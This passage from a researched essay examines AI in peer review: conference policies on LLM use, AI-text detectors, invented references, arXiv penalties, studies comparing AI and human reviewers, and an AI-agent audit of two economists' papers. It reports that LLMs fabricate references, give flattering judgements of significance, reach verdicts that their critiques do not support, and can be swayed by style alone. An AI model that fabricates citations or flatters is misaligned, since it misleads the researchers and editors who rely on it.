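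The organisers described the 795 reviews as about 1% of the total, which also understates the problem a little. Every violation came from a reviewer under Policy A, but the total includes reviews written under Policy B. If half of all reviews fell under Policy A, the rate among them would be about 2%.

The count doesn't show that the reviews were bad, either, and the organisers declined to judge their quality. A reviewer might have read the paper closely and asked an LLM to write up her notes. The AAAI-26 conference tested the separate question of whether AI reviews are any good by commissioning official ones. To enforce a promise, ICML rejected 497 papers without judging their quality, though they may have been sound and some already had a full set of reviews. Co-authors who had broken no rule lost their papers too. These are serious drawbacks, but if ICML had ignored the violations, it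 would have had little to offer the authors who had asked for review without LLMs.

### A detector as judge at NeurIPS

The organisers of the position paper track at NeurIPS 2026 had a harder problem, because they wanted to know whether people or AI had written the papers. A position paper argues for a view instead of reporting new results. The organisers required people to write the final text themselves and use AI only for "copy-editing or similar peripheral changes". Authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed this rule.

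The chairs then ran the submissions through Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector (NeurIPS, 2026). Pangram divides a paper into windows of about 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each contains AI-generated text. It flags windows with a probability above 0.75, and the paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged. A paper can therefore score 100% even if AI did not write every word.

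At these settings, 273 of 969 submissions (28.2%) scored 100%, up from 8.2% a year earlier. The chairs compared other venues, including FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing whose papers resemble position papers. The 2022 FAccT papers served as a control because they predate ChatGPT.

| Papers | Score of 100% | Score of 90% or more | Score of 50% or more | Number of papers |
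|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 159 |
| FAccT, 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |

The chairs worried that a few sentences might cause a large window to count as AI-generated, which could be unfair to authors who had stayed within the rules. They tried smaller windows on 10 position papers they had generated with ChatGPT. The average score was 100% with the default windows, 91% with windows of about 100 words, and 61.8% with windows of about 50. They chose 100 words, accepting that they would miss some AI-written papers to get a more precise reading of the rest. This change lowered the share of 2026 submissions scoring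 100% from 28.2% to 2.2%, and the share scoring at least 90% from 42.7% to 12.7%. The rise from 8.2% to 28.2% is therefore a fair comparison between two years at one setting, but it does not show that AI wrote 28.2% of the papers from start to finish.

The chairs also took a 100-word passage from each of 10 FAccT papers from 2022 and had an LLM alter the passages in ways ranging from correcting the spelling to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged the clearly forbidden uses and none of the permitted ones.

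On this basis the chairs desk-rejected 178 submissions, or 18.4%, normally without appeal. Of these, 77 scored at least 90%. Another 79 scored at least 80% and had an author with either another desk rejection or several solo submissions, at least one of them above 80%. The remaining 22 scored at least 50%, and their authors had denied using AI or had declared nothing.

A further 123 papers scored between 80% and 90%, and their authors could keep their place by proving that they had followed the rules. The chairs asked them for an audit trail in the form of a link to an online version of the paper with its edit history. The authors had to mark a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI edits, and the one they submitted. They also had to show that the AI edits had added no new substance and that people had checked the text afterwards. The chairs expect such audit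 trails to become standard.

### The objections and the chairs' reply

The most obvious complaint is about the burden of proof, since an author who wrote her paper honestly in a program that doesn't save old versions has no drafts to send. The rule quoted in the chairs' post called for a declaration from authors and did not mention keeping drafts. Even a complete record would normally not have helped the 178 authors who had no right of appeal.

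The validation samples were also small. None of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022 in the control group scored 50% or higher, which is strong evidence that Pangram rarely mistakes unaided human prose for AI text. But authors who used AI in permitted ways are most at risk of being wrongly flagged, and the chairs tested only 10 passages of that kind. If one permitted type of editing triggered the detector one time in five, there would still be about an 11% chance that all 10 passages passed. The high thresholds offset much of this risk, because a paper must trigger the detector in most of its windows before the chairs act on the score alone. They help least when the errors have a common cause, such as a writing style that Pangram misclassifies on every page.

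The rule about other desk rejections has the same weakness. If Pangram mistakes an author's style for AI writing in one paper, it will probably do the same in the next. The rule counts the second result as further evidence of guilt, even though it is not independent of the first.

Other critics object to letting a private company's product decide. Machine Heart's *When NeurIPS Flags Your Paper as AI‑Generated* describes how an author's Reddit complaint about a rejection started a debate over whether it is fair to rely on a closed-source detector. An author who asks why her paper failed gets a percentage, and neither she nor the chairs can inspect the reasons behind it, a difficulty Koskinen would recognise. Ortmann would presumably reply that good outside tests are enough, and the chairs do cite internal and external audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%, or fewer than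 one honest paper in a thousand. But the audits don't establish how Pangram treats the borderline editing at issue in this policy.

One rejected researcher ran the chairs' own papers through Pangram and got scores from 24% to 69%, according to PulseAugur's *NeurIPS desk-rejects papers using uncalibrated AI detector*. The researcher did not claim that AI had written the papers. None of these scores alone would have been enough for rejection. But if the settings were comparable, a paper scoring 69% would have been rejected even when its author truthfully declared that she used no AI.

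In their reply, the chairs accept that a careful author may use AI heavily and verify every line. But to reviewers, her paper looks the same as one whose author checked nothing, so somebody has to do the work of telling the two apart. The chairs think it "inappropriate for the research community as a whole" to bear that burden, so they place it on the authors who chose to use AI.

This is a good argument for demanding an audit trail, because authors can easily keep their drafts, while a reviewer can't reconstruct how somebody else wrote a paper. It is a weaker argument for refusing to look at the drafts of 178 people. Reviewing their records would have added to the chairs' work, but only modestly compared with the work of reviewing nearly a thousand papers.

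ICLR was more cautious for its 2026 conference. It too rejects papers whose authors used LLMs extensively without disclosing it, but it uses detectors only to decide which papers to examine more closely. It acts when a senior researcher overseeing the reviews finds concrete evidence, such as a false claim or a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. As a result, undeclared AI text that is fluent and accurate will usually get through.

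### References to papers that don't exist

An invented reference is much better evidence of AI use than writing style, because anyone can search for the paper and fail to find it. LLMs create these references by generating a plausible title and list of authors for a work that nobody wrote. Invented references have also appeared in court filings.

Peer reviewers often miss invented references. In 2026 the organisers of ACL, a leading conference on language technology, checked the final versions of papers they had already accepted. Software picked out suspicious references, senior organisers confirmed by hand that the cited works did not exist, and the conference rejected more than 100 papers. The authors had to resubmit through the normal process. The problem had been growing. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from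 ACL and two related conferences in 2024 and 2025, with half of those papers coming from the most recent event.

For a letter in *The Lancet*, Maxim Topaz and colleagues checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and identified 4,046 as invented, in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). LLMs may not have produced all of these references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) notes that the audit also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, as possible sources.

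Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references across four collections of papers. They measured the share of references whose titles matched nothing in the main databases, treated the share from before LLMs as ordinary error, and attributed the excess to invented references. This method estimates how many references were invented but doesn't prove that any particular one was. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.27% in the biomedical archive PubMed Central, and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts working papers in social science and law. The researchers projected about 146,932 invented references for the whole of 2025.

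Both audits show a steep rise in invented references, but their counts differ widely. Zhao and colleagues estimate about 8,000 a month in PubMed Central alone, twice what Topaz and colleagues found there in three years. Much of the difference probably comes from method. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the *Lancet* audit by Topaz and colleagues verified only references with a standard identifier, which a reference to a non-existent paper may well lack. The audit then confirmed cases individually. Its count is therefore closer to a minimum, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues depends on ordinary error having stayed constant since 2022.

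Smaller studies can be badly wrong. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in a set of surveys about AI were invented. The original method had misread the reference lists, and the corrected figure is about 0.14%.

The same difficulty limits automatic checking. Badalova and Mayr tested five reference checkers on 104 references, of which 33 were false or faulty. The most sensitive tool caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 good ones. If an editor used it on 10,000 references, and invented references were as common as on arXiv, it would catch about 38 of the 39 invented ones and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. The test documents may have been unusually hard, so the number of false alarms could be much lower in practice, but ACL was right to have people confirm each case.

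Existing safeguards stop only a minority of invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% get past arXiv's moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. They followed 2,241 biology preprints into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained after editing and peer review. Papers are corrected even less often after publication. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged remain uncorrected.

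It is less clear whether an invented reference means the rest of a paper is unreliable. After invented references turned up in papers accepted by NeurIPS, a post on the blog Statistical Modeling, Causal Inference, and Social Science (2026) discussed whether conferences should retract such papers or let the authors correct them. Zhao and colleagues found that most of the increase came from papers with a small proportion of untraceable references, and that papers whose references are mostly untraceable remain rare. This is consistent with authors doing real research but pasting in an LLM's suggested references without looking them up. An invented reference shows that nobody checked it, which is a reason to check the data too but does not prove that the data are wrong.

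### arXiv's penalty and its cap

arXiv takes the stricter view. In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced that if authors plainly hadn't checked what an LLM produced, "we can't trust anything in the paper", as FlowingData (2026) quotes him. The penalty is a one-year ban. He presented it as a clarification of an existing rule, under which everyone who signs a paper takes full responsibility for its contents, however they were made.

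In July, CERN Courier (2026) explained how the rule works, based on an interview with arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson. Suspension requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as an invented reference or a leftover note from the model to fill in the real numbers. arXiv finds such papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints. After a year, the author can ask to return. In some cases, arXiv will then accept only work that has passed peer review elsewhere, typically until the author has submitted three such papers.

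All co-authors normally share the blame, provided they agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, arXiv would let the group find and discipline whoever posted the paper, though arXiv might also suspend that person. The policy relies largely on authors being answerable for their papers. arXiv can act on one mistake that a responsible author would have caught, without knowing how much of the paper AI wrote or judging whether the research is any good.

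Such a rule is only as effective as the search for violations. Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). The main obstacle is the volume of papers. Gault (2026) reports that arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, and that it still relies on volunteer moderators.

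arXiv had already tried excluding a whole category. In late 2025 it stopped taking computer science review articles that had not passed peer review, citing the amount of LLM-written text among them. Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, tested that reasoning and found that LLM text was indeed more common in reviews than in other papers. But there are so many more of the other papers that those written by LLMs outnumbered LLM-written reviews by almost six to one.

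In October 2026 arXiv turned to a rule it can enforce without knowing whether authors used AI. Each author may now submit at most two papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. Avasthi (2026) objects that this makes the amount of science entering the record depend on how much time moderators can spare, when people working with AI can honestly finish a study in days. The cap does treat a careful, productive researcher the same as someone sending in junk. arXiv responds that a small group of authors was taking up a disproportionate share of the moderators' time, which delayed everyone else's papers by days or weeks.

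arXiv received 42,000 papers in October, the first month under the author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But October is a day longer than September, and the daily average barely changed, from about 1,345 to about 1,355. Submissions had doubled over the previous two years, so this may be the start of a levelling off, or just one flat month.

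## AI reviewers compared with human reviewers

ICML punished reviewers for breaking a promise not to use LLMs, but declined to say whether their reviews were bad. If an LLM reviews as well as current human reviewers, a ban deprives authors of useful criticism, but if it reviews worse, journals that rely on it will certify more unsound work.

Even if an AI review is better than a human one, the institution may not be able to tell. A conference has no list of the true faults in each paper to check reviews against. It usually has only other people's opinions of the review, and those people may have missed the same faults.

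It also matters which human reviewers the AI is up against. At ICLR 2026, 18,054 reviewers produced 76,139 reviews and had two weeks to do it, according to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026). Much of this work falls to graduate students, postdocs and junior professors, nearly always without pay, as Verma (2026) points out in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*

### The AAAI-26 pilot

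The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence received more than 30,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and nearly tripled its reviewing committee to over 28,000 people. The organisers also gave an AI review to all 22,977 main-track papers that went to full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how the system worked.

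It first converted each PDF into plain text with simple markup and kept both versions. An LLM then examined the paper in five stages, each with its own instructions and with the results of the earlier stages to hand:

1. Story: how the paper defines and frames its problem.
2. Presentation: whether it is clear and readable.
3. Evaluations: whether the experiments are sufficient. Here the LLM could run Python code.
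4. Correctness: whether the mathematics and algorithms are right, again with code to test them.
5. Significance: how the work compares with earlier research. Here the LLM could search the web, with instructions to cite only work published at relevant venues.

The LLM next drafted a review, criticised its own draft for unsupported claims, missing details and conflicts with the paper, and rewrote it. A further automatic check looked for problems such as ethical concerns or clues to the authors' identity, and a person inspected its critical judgements. The whole run took less than a day and cost under $1 a paper, paid by OpenAI as a sponsor.

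The organisers kept the AI's role small. Each AI review was labelled as such, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared beside at least two human reviews. The senior members who decided which papers went on to a second round could read the AI reviews, and authors whose papers advanced could reply to them.

Biswas and colleagues then surveyed authors and committee members and received 5,834 responses. In each response, the respondent rated statements about one review, human or AI, on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents rated AI reviews better than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest differences for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points that nobody had considered (0.61). They rated AI reviews worse on the other three, which were overemphasizing minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving bad suggestions (0.11).

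Among reviewers and chairs, 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a person would probably have caught. The most common complaint in written comments was that it judged novelty and importance poorly.

These are opinions from volunteers who knew which reviews came from a machine. Authors returned 575 questionnaires about AI reviews, so they commented on at most 2.5% of them, and people with strong views may have been the most likely to answer. Authors also supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors are harsher than committee members, perhaps because some had just had a paper rejected, the pooled averages make human reviews look worse than they were. This can't explain the whole result, because committee members also preferred the AI reviews, though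 by a smaller margin.

Only 13.8% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. This might be because the AI's points were unimportant, or because people had already made up their minds. The pilot couldn't show whether AI reviews improved the conference's decisions, because every paper received one and there was no comparison group.

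### Planted errors

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that depends less on opinion. They had an LLM insert faults into papers from the previous year's conference, one in each of 783 altered versions, and counted how many the review system caught. The system caught 64%, while the same kind of model given a single plain request caught 43%. The system's rate was highest for faults of correctness, at 76%, and lowest for faults of significance, at 45%. The stage dedicated to significance had caught 53% of the significance faults, so the system left some of the faults it found out of the final review.

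The 64% is not directly comparable with the result of the *BMJ* experiment, in which the average reviewer caught a third or less of the errors. The papers and the errors were of different kinds, no human reviewed the altered AAAI papers, and another LLM decided whether each review had identified the fault.

Counting only the faults caught also rewards a reviewer who objects to everything. Carnegie Mellon University, whose researchers had expert scientists judge individual review comments, has compared its own reviewing tool with two other public tools on 78 papers. CMU reports that its tool made 4.7 comments per paper with a precision of 95.5%, where precision is roughly the share of comments that hold up. The other two made 11.1 and 18.6 comments per paper, with precision of 59.8% and 57.6% respectively. An editor using the last tool would receive about eight bad comments per paper and have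 to work out which they are.

### King and Worthington's comparison

The AAAI reviewers were busy volunteers. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI with stronger human reviewers. They worked for rapidPeer, a service at Harvard that pays outside experts well to read a draft before its author submits it to a journal and to write at least a page and a half of advice. The sample included every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, for a total of 124 papers and 134 reviews. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 65 rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

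Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In the "matched" condition, it had the manuscript and the instructions that rapidPeer gives its human reviewers, but no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote these instructions before any judging began.

The main judge was GPT-5.5, which comes from a different company. It compared the two reviews in each pair overall and in up to seven areas, such as methods, framing and the use of sources. It was given every pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times, as Dolan (2026) explains in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*. Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten pairs each without knowing which review was which.

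| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's overall preference | AI review in 132 of 134 pairs, human review in none, no consistent choice in two |
| Former editors' preference | AI review in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Incorrect claims, AI reviews (matched condition) | 57 of 1,039 (5.5%) |
| Incorrect claims, human reviews | 152 of 956 (15.9%) |

The counts come from EconoTimes's *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). King and Worthington ranked the AI review first in 87% to 100% of pairs across the overall and area-by-area rankings. They also found no invented sources in the AI reviews.

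An AI judge might favor AI reviews for their style, so King and Worthington had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style. They also ran a comparison limited to reviews of similar length. The AI reviews kept their lead in both tests, as Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*. They also kept it when the judge had the full manuscript.

Those checks deal with style, but two models may also judge criticisms by similar standards. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores, where 1 is a perfect correlation. GPT-5.5 is therefore probably a less independent check on Claude than we might expect from a different company's model, and the near-perfect score of 132 out of 134 is weaker evidence than it first seems.

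The editors' verdicts don't have this problem. If their 30 judgements were independent of one another, such editors would probably prefer the AI review between 70% and 95% of the time, and even the bottom of that range favours the AI. But the editors had not read the manuscripts, so although they could tell which review was clearer and more helpful in tone, and often which was more specific, they could not tell whether its criticisms were true.

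That makes the count of incorrect claims the most informative number in the study. However, a claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it, so a false statement about other research would usually have counted as unverifiable. The count also leaves out problems that reviewers missed. Still, a threefold difference is large, and it conflicts with the AAAI survey, where respondents thought the AI made more technical errors than people did. The newer model may explain this, or the different subjects, since rapidPeer serves mostly social scientists.

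The sociologist Hendrik Erz raises other objections in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review* (2026). He notes that nearly all the papers were quantitative, that an LLM drew up the areas on which the reviews were compared, and that the editors may not have been experts in the papers' subjects. The first and third objections limit how far the result generalizes. The second matters mainly for the area-by-area rankings, and King and Worthington did ask experts to check the areas. Erz uses LLMs to review his own drafts and accepts that they are very good at it.

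King and Worthington disclose that they helped to create and run rapidPeer, but this conflict of interest would, if anything, have biased them towards the human reviews. Judging by this study, a good LLM probably gives authors in quantitative social science better advice than a well-paid expert does.

### Advice and verdicts

A journal also has to decide whether to publish a paper, but rapidPeer tells its reviewers not to concentrate on whether a paper suits a particular journal or meets a set standard. King and Worthington did not measure whether authors' papers improved. Turner, who had earlier argued for keeping AI in a supporting role, now thinks that position is too cautious for review advice but still right for publication decisions. He thinks a person who can answer for the decision should judge whether a sound paper is important enough to publish.

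Before its 2026 deadline, ICML offered authors feedback from a Google tool that only they could see. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues describe the feedback as totally separate from peer review. An institution that uses AI this way needs to know very little about the quality of the feedback, because authors can ignore bad comments.

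One of the few direct tests of verdicts comes from a cardiology journal. *AI as a peer reviewer* (Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2026) took 40 manuscripts, 20 that the journal had accepted and 20 it had rejected, and compared their 77 original human reviews with 41 reviews by LLMs. Two investigators first rewrote all the reviews in one format to hide their origin. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 on seven qualities. AI reviews averaged 13.2 out of 14 and human reviews 11.4, and Zancanaro and colleagues report that AI reviews scored significantly higher on five of the seven qualities.

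The AI's recommendation, however, matched the journal's final decision for 67.5% of manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority view of the human reviewers. A coin toss would match about half. Zancanaro and colleagues conclude that AI is "non-inferior" to human reviewers in this respect, but 40 manuscripts are too few to establish that. By a rough calculation, the figures are compatible with the AI being anywhere from about 26 percentage points worse to 17 points better.

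The comparison also favours the human reviewers, because the editors had read their reviews before deciding but had never seen the AI ones. An AI that does about as well despite this may be the better judge. Alternatively, the editors' decisions may be a poor standard, because all 40 manuscripts have since been published, including the 20 the journal rejected.

Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok reached a less favourable conclusion at another medical journal, *BMJ Open*. According to King and Worthington, they compared reviews of 119 articles and found that the human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. Rajakumar and colleagues think AI can screen for basic errors but lacks insight, critical judgement and awareness of context.

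The two medical studies disagree less than they appear to. The cardiology editors scored qualities that a reader can see in a single review, such as focus, balance and precision. Variety shows up only across many reviews, and a precise, well-written review can still make the same points as the last one. The choice of model could also explain some of the difference. CMU's researchers, who asked scientists to judge reviews in detail, found that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated of several human reviewers on 48.6% of papers. That is impressive, but on the other half of the papers an editor would have lost something by dropping that reviewer.

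LLMs' verdicts vary more from study to study than their advice does. *Current capabilities of large language models as peer reviewers* reports that human reviewers initially recommended rejecting 73% of 300 ophthalmology manuscripts, while ChatGPT and Gemini each recommended rejecting 2%. In the cardiology study, the LLMs recommended rejection for 41% of papers and at least major revision for the rest. An editor would not know how lenient or harsh an LLM's recommendations were without testing that model, with the same instructions, on her own journal's papers.

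### The case against handing over

Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce reviews at all. They say that any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of expert opinion and must prevent authors from raising their scores without improving the science, and that current systems fail both conditions.

To measure variety, they turned each review into a list of numbers that represents its content and wording, and calculated how similar the lists were. A score of 1 means that two lists point the same way. For a paper with *m* reviews,

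similarity within the paper = average of sim(*i*, *j*) over all *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairs of its reviews.

For the study, AI reviewers assessed 60 papers from ICLR 2026. Human reviews of the same paper had an average similarity of 0.811, compared with 0.882 for AI reviews. AI reviews of different papers were also more alike, with similarity scores of 0.553 for Claude and 0.646 for GPT-5.1, compared with 0.470 for human reviews. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared in fewer than 1%.

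The effect was much weaker in the reviews that ICLR actually received. A detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews as entirely AI-generated. These had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the others. Some of the others probably had AI help too, which would hide part of the difference.

When Baumann and colleagues repeated the analysis on only the parts of the reviews that list weaknesses and questions, the effect grew, so stock openings alone don't explain the similar wording. But text similarity can't show whether the reviewers miss the same errors, as the copied checkers did in the earlier example, and that is what matters to an institution. Some human variety is also not worth keeping. For example, some of the disagreement between the two NeurIPS committees in 2021 was probably just noise.

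Uniform reviewing would do more harm across a whole field than at one conference. At present, an author whose paper gets an unsympathetic reviewer can send it to another journal and probably get a different kind of reader, as may have happened with the 20 rejected cardiology papers. If every journal used the same model, they would all repeat its mistake about a paper, and each rejection would seem to confirm the earlier ones.

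On the second condition, Baumann and colleagues found that changing only a paper's style raised the scores AI reviewers gave it. The title of Ananya's *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026) indicates that the problem extends beyond their experiment. Good prose sways human reviewers too, but an author can test a paper on a public model as often as she likes before submitting it, which she can't do with her actual referees. King and Worthington suggest a partial remedy, in which authors submit an AI review made with the journal's public instructions and the editor obtains a second one with private instructions. Private instructions would make it harder to prepare a paper for the AI reviewer, but they wouldn't remove a weakness that the model has under any instructions.

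Baumann and colleagues also tested how well review scores predict ICLR's decisions. When an accepted and a rejected paper were compared at random, the average human score ranked the accepted paper higher about 82% of the time, and the average AI score about 71%. The test was uneven, so this gap is weak evidence that AI reviewers can't tell good papers from bad. ICLR papers had about four reviews each, and only a fifth of all reviews were AI-generated, so most papers in the comparison probably had one AI score and several human scores, and an average of several scores is steadier than a single score. The decision-makers had also read the human reviews, and may have discounted reviews that looked machine-written. The AI reviews came from reviewers who had apparently let a chatbot do their job, so they are a poor guide to what the five-stage AAAI system could do.

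The AI scores were also higher. In the 60-paper experiment, GPT averaged 7.3 and Claude 6.1, compared with 4.3 for human reviewers. A journal could correct for uniformly generous scores by raising its threshold, but that wouldn't help if the scores barely separated strong papers from weak ones.

### Reasons that may not support the verdict

An editor who doubts a human referee can read the reasons given and ask for more. Journals rely heavily on this to check reviewers whose expertise they lack, but it works only if the reasons are connected to the verdict. In *Beyond Final Decisions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is true of LLM reviewers. They had six models produce a summary, a critique, suggestions and a decision. They then checked whether each part supported the next, and altered one part at a time to see whether the decision changed.

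The summaries, critiques and suggestions in the AI reviews mostly fitted together, but they did not consistently support the decision to accept or reject. Critiques and suggestions from human reviews generally predicted the decision better than those the models wrote. The main analysis used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a small model well behind the current best, so the mismatch may be less common in the systems a journal would choose today. Where it does occur, an editor could find every criticism in an AI review correct and still have no good reason to accept its recommendation. The AAAI organisers avoided this problem by not asking the AI for a recommendation.

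Koskinen would see here a gap between the public justification for a result and the process that produced it. The gap hardly matters for individual criticisms, since anyone can check whether a number in a table conflicts with the text, however the AI found the problem. A researcher interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI's growing role as scientific peer reviewer* thinks AI is best at finding such inconsistencies and weaker at assessing novelty and significance, where some of its judgements come close to flattery. Nobody can check a paper's importance in the same way, so an editor who accepts the AI's judgement of it has to trust the AI's track record, and such records barely exist.

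Baumann and colleagues ask who is accountable when an AI-assisted review fails. Most human referees are anonymous, so nobody outside the journal can hold them accountable, which limits what journals stand to lose by using AI. But the editor knows who the referees are, and can ask them to defend a point or stop using those who are careless. With an AI reviewer, the editor can change the model or the instructions, which may correct mistakes more effectively than talking to a referee, but the editor is then responsible for the review. An editor who handles a few papers a week could perhaps take on that responsibility, but the chairs of a conference with 23,000 papers could not read enough of the reviews to take real responsibility for them.

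### The NeurIPS experiment

Most reviewing in the near future will probably involve a person and an LLM together, but the studies above mostly compare one with the other. NeurIPS designed an experiment on the combination for its 2026 conference. According to NeurIPS's *AI reviewing experiment*, reviewers in one condition may use an LLM with minimal guidance, and those in another get more structured guidance on how to work with it. Only reviewers who consent take part, and they review only papers whose authors have consented. The organisers log all exchanges between reviewer and LLM, with identities removed. The area chairs, who oversee the reviewing, assess the finished reviews without knowing which condition each reviewer was in.

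NeurIPS appears to have published no results by early December 2026. The blinding improves on the AAAI survey, and researchers could use the logs to check whether reviewers questioned the LLM's points or copied them, which is directly relevant to automation bias. But the measure of quality is again an opinion, this time that of the area chairs. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Peer Reviews at EMNLP 2026* (2026), from UT Austin, describes a study that aims to compare the factual accuracy of AI reviews as well as their usefulness, at a conference on language technology.

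None of these projects tests human and AI reviewers on the same papers with planted errors and counts what each group catches, misses and wrongly objects to. A journal could do this by repeating the *BMJ* exercise with both kinds of reviewer. If it also tested pairs of each kind, it could measure how often two reviewers miss the same error. It would need to know this before replacing its second referee with an AI.

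## An AI audit of published economics: the Saez and Zucman dispute

People can also use AI to review papers after publication, without an editor's invitation. In October 2026 a website called *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman* alleged 2,035 problems in 138 papers. The site's anonymous author used AI to check the papers. Saez and Zucman are economists at the University of California, Berkeley, known for their work on inequality and on taxing the rich.

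The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) publicised the site on 28 October in a post with the same title on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He thanked an anonymous reader for the work and called for "a radical revaluation" of the research and the policy arguments based on it. Californians were about to vote on an emergency tax on billionaires, the subject of Rosalsky's *Two economists studied California's billionaire tax. They reached wildly different conclusions* (2026).

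### The allegations

According to the site, two AI agents (LLMs that can run programs and work through many steps unaided) audited each paper. One ran on Claude Opus 5.5 and the other on GPT-6 Astra, and neither saw the other's work. Each recomputed the main numbers from the authors' files, checked whether cited sources supported the paper's claims, and probed its assumptions. A third agent then tried to refute every alleged problem, discarded those it refuted, looked for any that both auditors had missed, and graded the rest. The site counts 147 "major" problems, meaning ones that materially change a core number.

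It adds that 69% of the papers "have at least one". This probably means at least one major problem, since the first five papers on the site's list have between 11 and 22 problems each. EconoTimes's *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) instead takes it to mean a problem of any kind.

One of the audit's simpler allegations concerns a July 2026 working paper by Ben Tippet and Zucman. They propose that British households worth more than £100 million should pay at least 2% of their wealth in tax each year, with their income tax counting towards it, and estimate that this would raise £10.41 billion in 2026. Their estimate assumes that these households now pay income tax equal to 0.2% of their wealth. The audit alleges that the study they cite gives 1.2% for people worth between £100 million and £1 billion, who would then owe an extra 0.8% of their wealth instead of 1.8%. Using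 the higher rate, the audit estimates that the tax would raise £8.01 billion, 23% less.

Other entries are disagreements about method. In one paper, Saez and Zucman count all corporate tax as paid by shareholders, while government agencies assume that workers and other investors pay part of it. According to the audit, the tax rate of the top 1% has fallen by about 8–10 percentage points since 1950 under the agencies' rules, not 13. Economists have long argued about who bears this tax, so a reader could accept the audit's figures without agreeing that the paper contains an error.

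The audit's most damaging claim is that, of the 722 major and moderate problems that push a result clearly one way, 703 (97%) make the paper's conclusion look stronger than it should. Economists who favoured one conclusion could produce this pattern, but so could the audit's method. The third agent graded problems by how far they undermine the paper's headline claim, so a mistake whose correction would *strengthen* that claim was less likely to count as major or moderate. Running the same agents on papers by economists who oppose wealth taxes would help separate the two explanations, but the site describes no such comparison.

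The nearest thing to a comparison group comes from *The Economist*, which Cowen (2026) quotes in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*. The magazine and Refine, a company that checks research with AI, examined 100 randomly chosen papers that the top five economics journals had recently accepted. They flagged 4,158 issues, or about 42 per paper, compared with about 15 per paper in the anonymous audit. So 2,035 problems in 138 papers is not remarkable. However, only one in ten of the journal papers had a grave error, far below the audit's 69%. Saez and Zucman's work may be worse than average, the audit may use "major" more freely, or Refine's human reviewer, who checked the papers for serious errors, may have thrown out false alarms that the audit would have kept.

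### Zucman's reply

Zucman replied on 29 October, in posts that Kelkar quotes and summarises. He wrote that "our code and data are public", and that researchers around the world had for many years scrutinised the work thoroughly and discussed comments, extensions and refinements at conferences and in journals. "This is how science operates," he added. He called the post, and especially Cowen's promotion of it, a hit job. He also called Cowen a "merchant of doubt", compared him to people who denied that smoking is harmful and that global warming is real, and brought up Cowen's connection to the investor Peter Thiel. Saez appears not to have replied publicly.

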